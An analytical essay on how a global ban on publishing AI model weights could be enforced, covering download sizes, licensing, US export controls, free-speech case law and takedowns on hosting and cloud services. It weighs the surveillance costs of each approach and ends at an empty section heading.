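# Surveillance and civil-liberties costs of enforcing a global ban on publishing AI model weights

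## What a ban on publishing model weights would have to stop

Model weights are the numbers that a trained AI model uses to turn inputs into outputs. During training, a program runs the model on a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone who has those files, software to load them and enough computing power can run the model, a process engineers call inference. Some developers keep the files private, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT, and users send text in and get text back without handling the weights. Others let anyone download the files, and a model released that way is called an open-weight model.

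A publication ban would forbid such a release for some class of models, usually the most capable. No global ban is in force. Supporters fear that a freely downloadable model could help attackers break into computer systems or build biological weapons, and that nobody could switch it off afterwards. Critics answer that files are easy to copy, so a government trying to enforce the ban would end up monitoring hosting sites, file-sharing networks, private messages and home computers. Whether enforcement would require this depends on what the ban has to stop.

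### How weights spread

Developers commonly publish model weights on Hugging Face, a website that hosts model files for anyone to download. According to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, a developer that publishes weights can no longer withdraw access to the model or see what users do with it. Hugging Face can take the files down, but people who have already downloaded them can share them by other routes. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer network in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party controls the distribution.

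Users also change the models they download. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, costs far less than training a new one. NTIA warned that hostile users can remove a model's safeguards this way and then circulate the altered version. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller but somewhat reduces the model's quality. One release can therefore produce many files with different contents.

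How fast they travel depends mostly on their size, which follows from a short formula:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with a trillion weights takes about 1 terabyte (TB) at 8 bits per weight and 500 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits. A model with 20 billion weights takes about 10 GB at 4 bits. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second can move it in about 2.2 hours.

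The main models in the *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, have a trillion weights. The company's newer release, described in *Kimi K3*, has 2.8 trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each.

| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Size by the formula | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 20 billion | 4 | 10 GB | 80 seconds |
| Kimi K2, if stored at 4 bits | 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 1.1 hours |
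| Kimi K2, if stored at 8 bits | 1 trillion | 8 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours |
| Kimi K3, compressed by a third party | 2.8 trillion | 2.5 | 875 GB | 1.9 hours |
| Kimi K3, as released | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours |

The formula gives a slightly low figure. Users on the discussion page of Moonshot AI's repository put the actual Kimi K3 download at about 1.56 TB in 96 files, which would take nearly three and a half hours. Formats of this type store some scaling numbers alongside the weights, and parts of a model often stay at higher precision. Still, Kimi K3 fits on a two-terabyte portable drive that someone could mail. But the cheapest new hardware the same users could suggest for running the model cost about $100,000.

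The compressed version in the table, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, was online by early August 2026, within about two weeks of the original. Its maker asked for donations on the page, explaining that large models are expensive to host and that storage on Hugging Face was becoming the main bottleneck. Although copying a terabyte once is cheap, the expense of offering it free to everyone pushes the biggest files towards a few large hosts.

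### Five things a law could forbid

"Banning open weights" can mean at least five different prohibitions, and they ask very different things of an enforcer.

| What the law forbids | Whom it binds | What an enforcer must observe |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | Developers able to train a covered model | Which developers hold covered models, and whether those weights have appeared in public |
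| Hosting | Model repositories, cloud storage firms, website operators | The files these services offer to the public, and whether any of them is a covered model or an altered copy |
| Passing copies on | Anyone who has a copy | Transfers between private parties, over peer-to-peer networks, in messages or on physical drives |
| Possession | Anyone who has a copy | The contents of private disks and private cloud accounts |
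| Running the model | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware | What computations are under way, in data centres and on personal machines |

First publication is the easiest of these to detect because it happens in public, where an official with a web browser can see it. An anonymous uploader may be harder to identify, but few organisations can train a frontier model, so the initial list of suspects is short. Hosting is also public, but the enforcer has to recognise the model under a new name and perhaps in a new format. Evidence of private copying and possession is in places that police in most democracies cannot search without a reason to suspect a particular person.

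Running a model the size of Kimi K3 may be easier to detect than owning a copy, so policing use may not be the most intrusive part of a ban. Running it takes several racks of data-centre chips, which draw power, cost money and usually belong to a company with customer records, whereas a copy on a shelf leaves no trace. A 10 GB model needs only [a good home computer](), so running it is about as easy to hide as owning it.

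A legislature can adopt any of these without the others. NTIA described even milder options, such as staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually while watching for harm, or a government review of a model's licence before the developer publishes the weights.

### From the Gladstone plan to Kimi K3

The best-known early proposal for a ban came in February 2024 from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that briefs US officials on AI. The State Department commissioned the plan under a $250,000 federal contract, but the views were Gladstone's own. Its executive summary, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), called for a new agency with power to license AI development, criminal and civil liability, and an international agency to monitor and verify compliance. According to The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models*, the full plan also recommended outlawing the release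 of advanced models' weights, possibly with prison terms for violators, and Gladstone expected much of the industry to find this too harsh. In July 2024 NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions were warranted, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. Later proposals, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft international agreement and Plan A, rely more on controlling chips and data centres.

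Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reported that independent measures placed the model within one generation of the American frontier. On 20 July, *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) revealed that US officials had considered four restrictions on Chinese models the year before. One was to add Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence. The others were an official advisory discouraging use of the models, an executive order allowing US companies to host them only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, and supply-chain rules. Colleagues who feared for innovation blocked all four, but Kimi K3 revived the idea of restricting Chinese models.

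None of the four was strictly a publication ban. Moonshot could have kept posting its weights from Beijing, and the burden would have fallen on American firms that wanted to host or use them. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), administration officials defended open models but accused Moonshot of distillation, or training its model on the outputs of one of Anthropic's models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. That same week, British and American government evaluators found Kimi K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, so a ban limited to dangerous models might not have covered it.

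Industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first, by ComplexDiscovery's count, and eventually about 270, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", arguing that defenders need capable models too and that closed systems concentrate power and risk.

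Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out. Some critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a post published by Anthropic on 27 July, writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. An anonymous source had told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open models every three to five months. The source named no company, so both this account and Amodei's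 denial can be true.

Mandatory testing does not avoid the question of a ban, though, because somebody has to decide what happens to models that fail. A writer for Tech Policy Press argued that reviews will be ineffective unless models that fail them are banned. For an open-weight model, that means a ban on publishing the weights if the model fails.

The US government has not gone that far. In August the administration reportedly exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary pre-release review, while limits on the use of Chinese models were still being negotiated separately (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). As of mid-October, Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, had found no Entity List action over distillation. The Chinese government has not settled its position either. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called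 for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, read this as a balance the government has yet to strike.

The closest thing to a Chinese restriction was a company policy. On 3 December DeepSeek, which had long published open weights, said it would withhold any model that matched the most advanced models in a dangerous field unless its own analysis showed an adequate safety margin. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that the policy was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day.

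### The surveillance objection

Advocates of open weights often argue that copying can't be stopped. Tech Policy Press quoted the technology reporter Tony Peng as saying, "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." By the arithmetic above, that is true of small models. Kimi K3 would take hours to download on a gigabit line, but only about 21 minutes at a data centre with a connection ten times faster. Tom's Hardware likewise suggested that downloadable weights could make an outright US ban nearly impossible.

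Private use is also worth protecting. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argued in Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that a dissident who plans a protest with a company's chatbot leaves a record that a government can demand, while a model on her own laptop leaks nothing. Gladstein did not claim that a ban would need surveillance, but an enforcer searching for copies would have to invade the privacy he values. The programmer Jeremy Howard made a related argument earlier, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He objected to licensing powerful models because they are "general-purpose computing devices", and nobody can guarantee that they won't be misused, just as nobody can build a computer that is incapable of sending a blackmail threat.

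Put together, the objection runs as follows.

1. Once a developer has published weights, nobody can recall the copies.
2. A ban is worth having only if it keeps dangerous models from people who would misuse them, and a single surviving copy could supply them all.
3. So stopping publication requires stopping every later copy.
4. Later copies sit on private disks and move through file-sharing networks, private messages and the post, where they look much like other large files.
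5. An enforcer can find them there only by inspecting the disks and communications of people whom nobody suspects of anything.
6. Inspection on that scale would cost more in privacy, anonymity and free speech than the ban could gain.

The conclusion is that governments should not adopt the ban. Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, which NTIA, the signatories of the industry letter and Amodei all accept. Premises 4 and 5 are largely factual claims about networks and computers, and premise 6 is a value judgement that depends on how dangerous the models are. The conclusion depends most on premise 3, because without it a government could forbid first publication, and perhaps hosting too, and leave private disks alone.

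There are reasons to doubt this claim. The Tech Policy Press writer compared it with the slogan that if guns are outlawed only outlaws will have guns, and replied that gun bans have improved public safety without perfect compliance. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because seizing a drive, unlike seizing a gun, leaves many other copies in existence. But it does show that premise 2 sets a strict standard. A ban that kept a model away from most careless or unskilled users might be worth having even if a determined group could still get the model. However, the strict standard is right if one such group could start a pandemic with the model's help.

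A law against first publication can do nothing about models that are already public, such as Kimi K3, which has been downloadable since 27 July. If a developer never releases a model, there are no public copies to hunt for, and premise 3 matters only if someone steals or leaks the weights, or if a developer in a country outside the agreement publishes an equivalent model. Those are serious exceptions. Harris and colleagues reported in 2024 that many technical staff at frontier laboratories privately thought their employers' security was inadequate against a sophisticated thief.

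Size also matters because, as NTIA noted, large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which makes takedown requests more effective against them than against small models. Khawam (2026) similarly argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints, the stages that nearly everyone must pass through and few actors control. The earliest chokepoint is the developer, before it publishes the weights.

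## Stopping release at the developer: licences, export controls and free speech

Companies in several industries need official permission before selling a dangerous product, and a rule for AI developers could copy those arrangements. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compared three American regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through several stages of testing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues one permit for building a reactor and another for running it. For AI, they considered checkpoints before a company trains a model, publishes its weights or sells access to it online. A publication ban needs only the second of these.

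### From capability test to penalty

A licensing agency would first have to decide which models to test. The usual yardstick is the amount of computation that went into training, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights active per token × tokens of training data

where a token is a word or part of a word. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about 15.5 trillion tokens. Only about 32 billion of its trillion weights are active for any one token, so the formula gives roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A US export rule of January 2025 set its threshold at 10²⁶, more than thirty times higher. An agency that looked only at computation could therefore miss a strong model.

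Evaluators would then try to make the model do what legislators fear, such as breaking into a computer network or giving usable advice on a pathogen. An open-weight model needs a harsher test than a hosted one, so a model that passes as a paid service might fail as a download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) pointed out that users can get round an open-weight model's safeguards, so evaluators have to test a version with the safeguards removed.

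Next, the agency grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions. Few conditions have much effect, because the developer cannot control the weights after publishing them. But the agency can delay a release, for instance until software companies have fixed the flaws the model can find.

The penalty for publishing without a licence comes last. It can't undo the release, so it can only deter. That should work well on a company with offices, bank accounts and named executives, but much less well on an anonymous employee with a portable drive.

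The agency running this system needs records of large training runs, access to the models, some assurance about developers' security, and staff who notice when weights appear in public. It needs no information about the people who use AI. The monitoring would mainly affect developers' employees, because a company liable for leaks has good reason to log who opens the weights and to inspect what leaves the building. This is intrusive, but it affects a small group who chose sensitive jobs, and defence contractors already work this way.

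### Where a licence runs out

A licence binds only developers within reach of the government that issues it. US export controls have limited the computing power available to Chinese companies, but Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive open-weight models, partly because better algorithms can make up for scarce hardware. According to an article in Just Security, closing down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. This is a good argument against a ban by one country. A global ban would avoid the problem only if every country with a capable developer joined and enforced it, and more efficient training keeps increasing the number of capable developers.

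Weights can leak even when the developer obeys the law. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

A small risk at each developer adds up. If ten developers hold covered models and each has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of losing the weights, the chance of at least one loss within five years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.2 per cent lowers the total to about 10 per cent. These percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real rate, but they suggest how much a narrow ban would depend on security. Not every loss would put the weights on the internet, though, since a foreign intelligence service that stole them would probably keep them to itself.

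A licence also cannot stop people from improving models that are already public. Someone who fine-tunes Kimi K3 to be better at hacking needs nothing from Moonshot, and may have too little computing power for a regulator to notice.

### The exemption for published files

The United States already has a licensing system for sensitive technology, so officials keep turning to it. Export controls are federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). The Commerce Department runs the part that covers AI, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

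These regulations generally don't cover technology and software published without restrictions on who may receive them. The exemption makes sense for textbooks and scientific papers, but for AI it has the odd result that a company may need a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad but not to post them publicly for the whole world.

The January 2025 rule kept this exemption. It created a new control, 4E091, that covered only the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the control would have loosened as open models improved. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

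The Commerce Department could narrow the export-control exemption for published weights, but it would then have to defend the change in court. The exemption is a regulation, and the department has narrowed it before. In 2020 it ruled that files ready to make a gun on a 3D printer stay under export control even after someone posts them online. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this gap "effectively unsolvable", because nobody can control weights after publication and the First Amendment is an obstacle to blocking publication. The post is right that weights can't be controlled once published, but it overstates the legal obstacle.

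### When a rule about access becomes an identity check

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Khawam wrote that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality. The government lifted the order about three weeks later, according to *The crypto wars are back*, a blog post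 by the security company Corgea.

Nationality is harder to check than location. A company can guess a user's country from an internet address, although some users will disguise it. But it has to see a document to learn whether someone in Chicago is a citizen. Every American user must show one too, because the company has no other way to tell who is exempt.

Anthropic could cut off access to its model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that once the model has been downloaded, so it would have to make the check before each download. Another article in Just Security argued that export controls on open models would require know-your-customer checks, in which a business establishes who its customers are before serving them, and would destroy "the core of open access". Such controls would also do little about misuse by Americans. A customer who passed the check could still give a copy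 of the file to anyone.

Something similar has already happened with files for 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes such files and at first let anyone download them from its website. New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who lack a manufacturer's licence. The company now screens visitors and turns away unlicensed people in New Jersey and everyone outside the United States.

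A complete ban on publishing weights can intrude less on privacy than a partial one, because nobody has to show a passport if nobody may download them. A rule that admits only some people preserves more public access but takes away more anonymity.

The US Supreme Court has treated this loss of anonymity as a free-speech problem. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The justices thought people would hesitate to request such material under their own names. Someone who had to register to download a Chinese model could make a similar complaint, if a court accepted that the First Amendment protects model weights as it does printed matter.

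### Whether code is speech

The closest precedents come from disputes over computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, but export regulations required him to get a licence first. Source code is the text that programmers write and read, and another program must translate it into object code before a computer can run it. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges held that source code is expression when cryptographers use it to explain their ideas, and that the regulations unlawfully required a licence to publish. Judge Betty Fletcher objected that officials could "restrain speech indefinitely with no clear criteria for review", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*.

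Bernstein's victory carries less legal weight than its reputation suggests. Within five months, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the case became moot before the rehearing. The opinion therefore binds no court, even in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor challenged the same regulations because he wanted to post encryption code on his website. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges left the regulations in place and told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction survives if it serves an important public interest and doesn't burden speech much more than necessary.

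*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that bypassed the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, accepted that both source code and object code can carry information from one programmer to another. It still upheld the ban on distributing the program, because the law was aimed at what the code did to a DVD. It also upheld an order barring the defendant from linking to sites that carried the program.

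The most recent ruling, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), gives code less protection. Defense Distributed had first fought the State Department, which used export rules to stop it from posting its files. That dispute ended in a settlement, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts. A New Jersey law led to the second dispute, and on 12 February the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Anyone who wants its protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Judge Cheryl Krause compared this to bank robbery, which nobody has a right to commit even if it teaches others how to do it. The court told judges to consider the kind of code, who sends it to whom, how and why people use it, and what it communicates, if anything.

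The company lost because its complaint didn't explain which files did what, and the judges never decided whether the gun files are speech. In April the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to settle whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only with extra evidence that it expresses something. In September the justices told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). They may still decline the case, but if they take it, their answer will matter for model weights too.

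### Whether weights are speech

No Supreme Court ruling settles whether the First Amendment protects publishing model weights. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) makes the simplest argument against protection, which is that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher agreed, adding that engineers don't discuss a model one number at a time. They compared weights to object code and wrote that the Ninth Circuit had declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*. That overstates the precedent. As the Third Circuit pointed out, the *Bernstein* judges expressed no opinion on object code because nobody had given them evidence of expressive uses, and the *Corley* judges were willing to protect it.

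A second argument against free-speech protection concerns models' outputs. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argued that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle is not a message from one human to another, since everyone at the company may disagree with it. The law professor Peter Salib also denied that a model's outputs are protected speech, but thought that models might get the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers.

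On the other side, Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relied on Americans' right to receive information from any source and on AI companies' right to editorial control, which they exercise when they choose training data and decide how a model should behave. Another essay in Lawfare went further, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be pure speech themselves, though it acknowledged that this was contestable.

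Barthold's argument is stronger for a model's answers than for its weights. Under a publication ban, a developer could still offer the same model, with the same editorial choices, as a hosted service. Users would lose the ability to run it privately and to change it. That loss matters a great deal to the dissident in Gladstein's example, but it is harder to describe as losing a right to hear a particular message.

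Researchers have the best claim to First Amendment protection, because some of them study weights directly to learn how a model works, and the file gives them information that no written summary can replace. Under the Third Circuit's test, the First Amendment might then cover weights that one laboratory sends to another for study, but not the same file when a company releases it as a product. This distinction would be hard to apply to a public download, which serves both purposes.

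### Licences as prior restraint

Even if courts treat weights as speech, a licensing requirement could survive, but it would need careful design. It would be a prior restraint, an official bar on publication in advance, which American judges view with more suspicion than punishment afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

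In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge found that the government had met a test of this kind and barred the magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. While the case was on appeal, a newspaper published similar material, and the government dropped the case. Mark and Scher doubted that the precedent would help much with AI, because the government could point to what hydrogen bombs had done and has no comparable evidence about AI models. The case also shows that an injunction can quickly become useless when someone else has the same information.

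Mark and Scher expected courts to treat a licensing system more leniently than an injunction of this kind, if the system had four safeguards from older cases about film censorship and parade permits. The standards for approval must be clear, the agency must decide promptly, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

The strictness of a court's review would also depend on what the capability test measured. If the agency refused a licence because of what a model could say, such as how to make a pathogen, a court might call the rule content-based and so apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher thought a rule about biological weapons could still pass. They relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated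 terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without proof of an imminent attack. But a vague standard would be legally weak and dangerous for speech. An official who can refuse a model for being "unsafe" can pressure developers to change what it says about politics. DeepSeek's R1 model, which refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, is an example of political control.

Several proposals in 2026 tried to limit that discretion:

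- Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argued that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.
- The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosures, judicial review and perhaps an override by Congress.
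- Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.
- *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on a personal blog, accepted the blocking of releases only as a rare step.

Vagle's approach seems the most sensible, because the safeguards are worth having whichever way the courts rule. But the safeguards can conflict with one another. A serious test for dangerous capabilities takes time, and a six-month review amounts to a refusal for a developer whose model will be outdated by the end of it. Evidence about cyberweapons or pathogens may have to stay secret, which makes it harder for an applicant to contest a decision. This would be a particular concern under a bill from Senator Mark Warner that, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), would require review by the National Security Agency, an intelligence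 service, and back the requirement with penalties.

Congress would probably have to pass such a law before any agency could run a licensing system. Mark and Scher pointed to the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Thorlin's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) also concluded that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

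### Human-rights law outside the United States

European judges would probably spend less time on whether weights are speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, and the European Court of Human Rights reads it broadly. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), the court applied it to a company and to the technical means of receiving broadcasts. In a 2013 decision about two founders of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, the court held that Article 10 covered their service but that their convictions were justified.

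A government would therefore have to justify the licence by showing that the restriction had a clear basis in law, served an aim such as national security or public safety, and was necessary in a democratic society. Unlike an unexplained order, a statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would have a fair chance of passing this test, particularly since the court usually gives governments some latitude on national security. A refusal would be easier to defend if the agency had first considered a milder measure, such as a delayed release.

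Article 19 of the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights sets a similar test. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, so it would not constrain one of the two governments that matter most to a global ban. The American Convention on Human Rights, which binds most of Latin America, is stricter. Its Article 13 bars nearly all censorship in advance but lets governments impose liability afterwards. If weights count as information under that article, a country such as Brazil or Mexico might be able to punish a harmful release but not require a licence for it.

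The European Convention on Human Rights allows prior restraint, but the court examines it with particular care. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), two newspapers challenged injunctions against reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer. The court accepted the injunctions up to July 1987, when the book went on sale in the United States, but found that keeping them in place after that violated the convention because the information was no longer secret. By the same reasoning, a European government could defend refusing a licence while no comparable model was public, but would struggle to justify refusing one after a developer elsewhere had published such a model.

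## Removing weights from hosting sites and cloud services

Once weights are public, enforcement falls first on the companies that host model files for download and the cloud companies that run models for paying customers. Both have known addresses and already remove other kinds of illegal material.

### What a model host can see

Hugging Face held more than 1.2 million models by 2025, according to Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt's *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). Nvidia is buying the company and has promised to keep it open to the whole industry, according to Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion*. Each model is stored in a repository, which Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* defines as all of a project's files and their entire revision history. If a moderator deletes a file only from the latest version, it may still be available in an earlier one, so thorough removal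 requires deleting the whole repository.

Hugging Face can open these files, and it also collects data about its users. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a privacy policy under which the company automatically records the date and location of a session, login details, device type and IP address, which identifies an internet connection. ConductAtlas also quotes a clause that allows access to private content without the user's consent, for security or to meet a legal duty. Someone who downloads a model without logging in still reveals an IP address, which an internet provider can usually match to a household.

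Uploaders are more exposed. The French data protection authority, CNIL, set out to map how models on Hugging Face descend from one another, using a database that anyone can download. According to CNIL's *Open source AI project*, the database includes each uploader's pseudonym and name. A regulator looking for descendants of a banned model could start with this database without a court order.

ModelScope, a Chinese host run by Alibaba, also receives each downloader's file request and network address, because any website needs both to send a file. Chinese law also requires people to register with their real identity before they post online.

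### From complaint to removal

Hugging Face relies heavily on complaints. According to its *Moderation* page, a user who reports a repository chooses a reason and writes a description, and the site then opens a public discussion. People can also complain privately. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member posting as no-mad told the owners of an image app, after one such complaint, that their gallery broke the rules. The owners could keep editing the app and would get it back once they fixed the problem. Clear violations get no such grace period, because the content policy quoted by ConductAtlas subjects them to immediate action.

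Copyright complaints follow a more formal route under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The owner sends a notice, and the host removes the files. If the uploader objects, the host can restore them unless the owner goes to court. The deadline is 14 US business days at Hugging Face, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, and 10 to 14 days at the code-sharing site GitHub, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*.

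A publication ban could borrow most of this procedure, but a regulator would have to send the notices, because a developer that published its weights on purpose won't complain about copies. The regulator would also want less publicity, since public discussion of a banned model advertises it and a warning to the uploader gives everyone else time to save the files. It would be safer for the host to cut off access first and hear objections afterwards, provided it hears them quickly.

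### What cloud companies can see

Cloud companies offer AI models in two ways, and a ban would affect them differently.

| Service | What the company normally sees | How it could enforce a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Model host | Files, accounts, IP addresses | Delete the repository and block identical uploads |
| Cloud company offering a ready-made model | The model, the customer, and prompts and answers as they pass through | Drop the model from its catalogue |
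| Cloud company renting out servers | The customer, the hardware and the hours of use, but not the files | Close the account after a tip or an investigation |

Removing a model from a catalogue is the least intrusive measure in the table. The company already knows which models it offers, so it can comply without reading any prompts, and access ends for every customer at once. Some companies don't keep prompts anyway. When Hugging Face passes a customer's request to another firm that runs the model, it keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days but doesn't store the prompt or the answer, according to its *Security & Compliance*.

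Enforcing rules about how people use a permitted model takes more surveillance than removing a banned one. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, let visitors generate pictures through OctoML, a company that received their prompts and ran the models on Amazon's servers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* found that OctoML executives knew some of the pictures might count as child pornography. They could know this only because they could see what people were making.

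Rented servers are harder to police than hosting sites because a customer can load any file under any name. The cloud company would have to search customers' disks or check customers' identities before renting to them. Identity checks would in effect control access to chips rather than to weights.

### Whom removal would stop

Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University, who drew the comparison with gun bans, thinks that hosting sites and cloud companies give a government enough control. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he opposes a general ban on open models and would outlaw only those that fail a safety assessment. He argues that people who wanted an outlawed model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban can reach all of these companies.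 He adds that driving a model underground would make it as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as other services on the dark web.

The first claim is roughly right for the largest models, which few people can run at home or afford to distribute. Sending Kimi K3's 1.56 TB to 1,000 people would cost $78,000 at an assumed price of 5 cents per gigabyte, while sending them a 10 GB model would cost $500. A small model also runs on a home computer, and it can stay available on an obscure website, or without any website if users share it over BitTorrent, so nobody would have to go through Hugging Face or Amazon to distribute or run it.

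MacCarthy's second claim is plausible for businesses, which have lawyers, auditors and customers who ask questions. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, made a similar but more modest argument in June 2026, that a state can stop companies from hosting or using a model without stopping every download. He is correct, and his argument rebuts the weak version of the surveillance objection, that a ban achieves nothing unless police search every laptop. But it shows only that a government can reduce commercial use. Amodei's reply that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses still applies.

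Removal therefore works best against the people who pose the least danger, and they would bear most of the burden. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in August 2026, and most of the people who downloaded them presumably had ordinary purposes.

Blocking ordinary companies could still affect attackers indirectly. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes a product director at the Chinese developer Z.ai who said the company had to be open for people to use its models. If foreign companies could no longer host or use a banned model, a developer would have less to gain from publishing the next one. That might reduce the supply of new dangerous weights, although it would not remove existing copies.

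### The LLaMA leak

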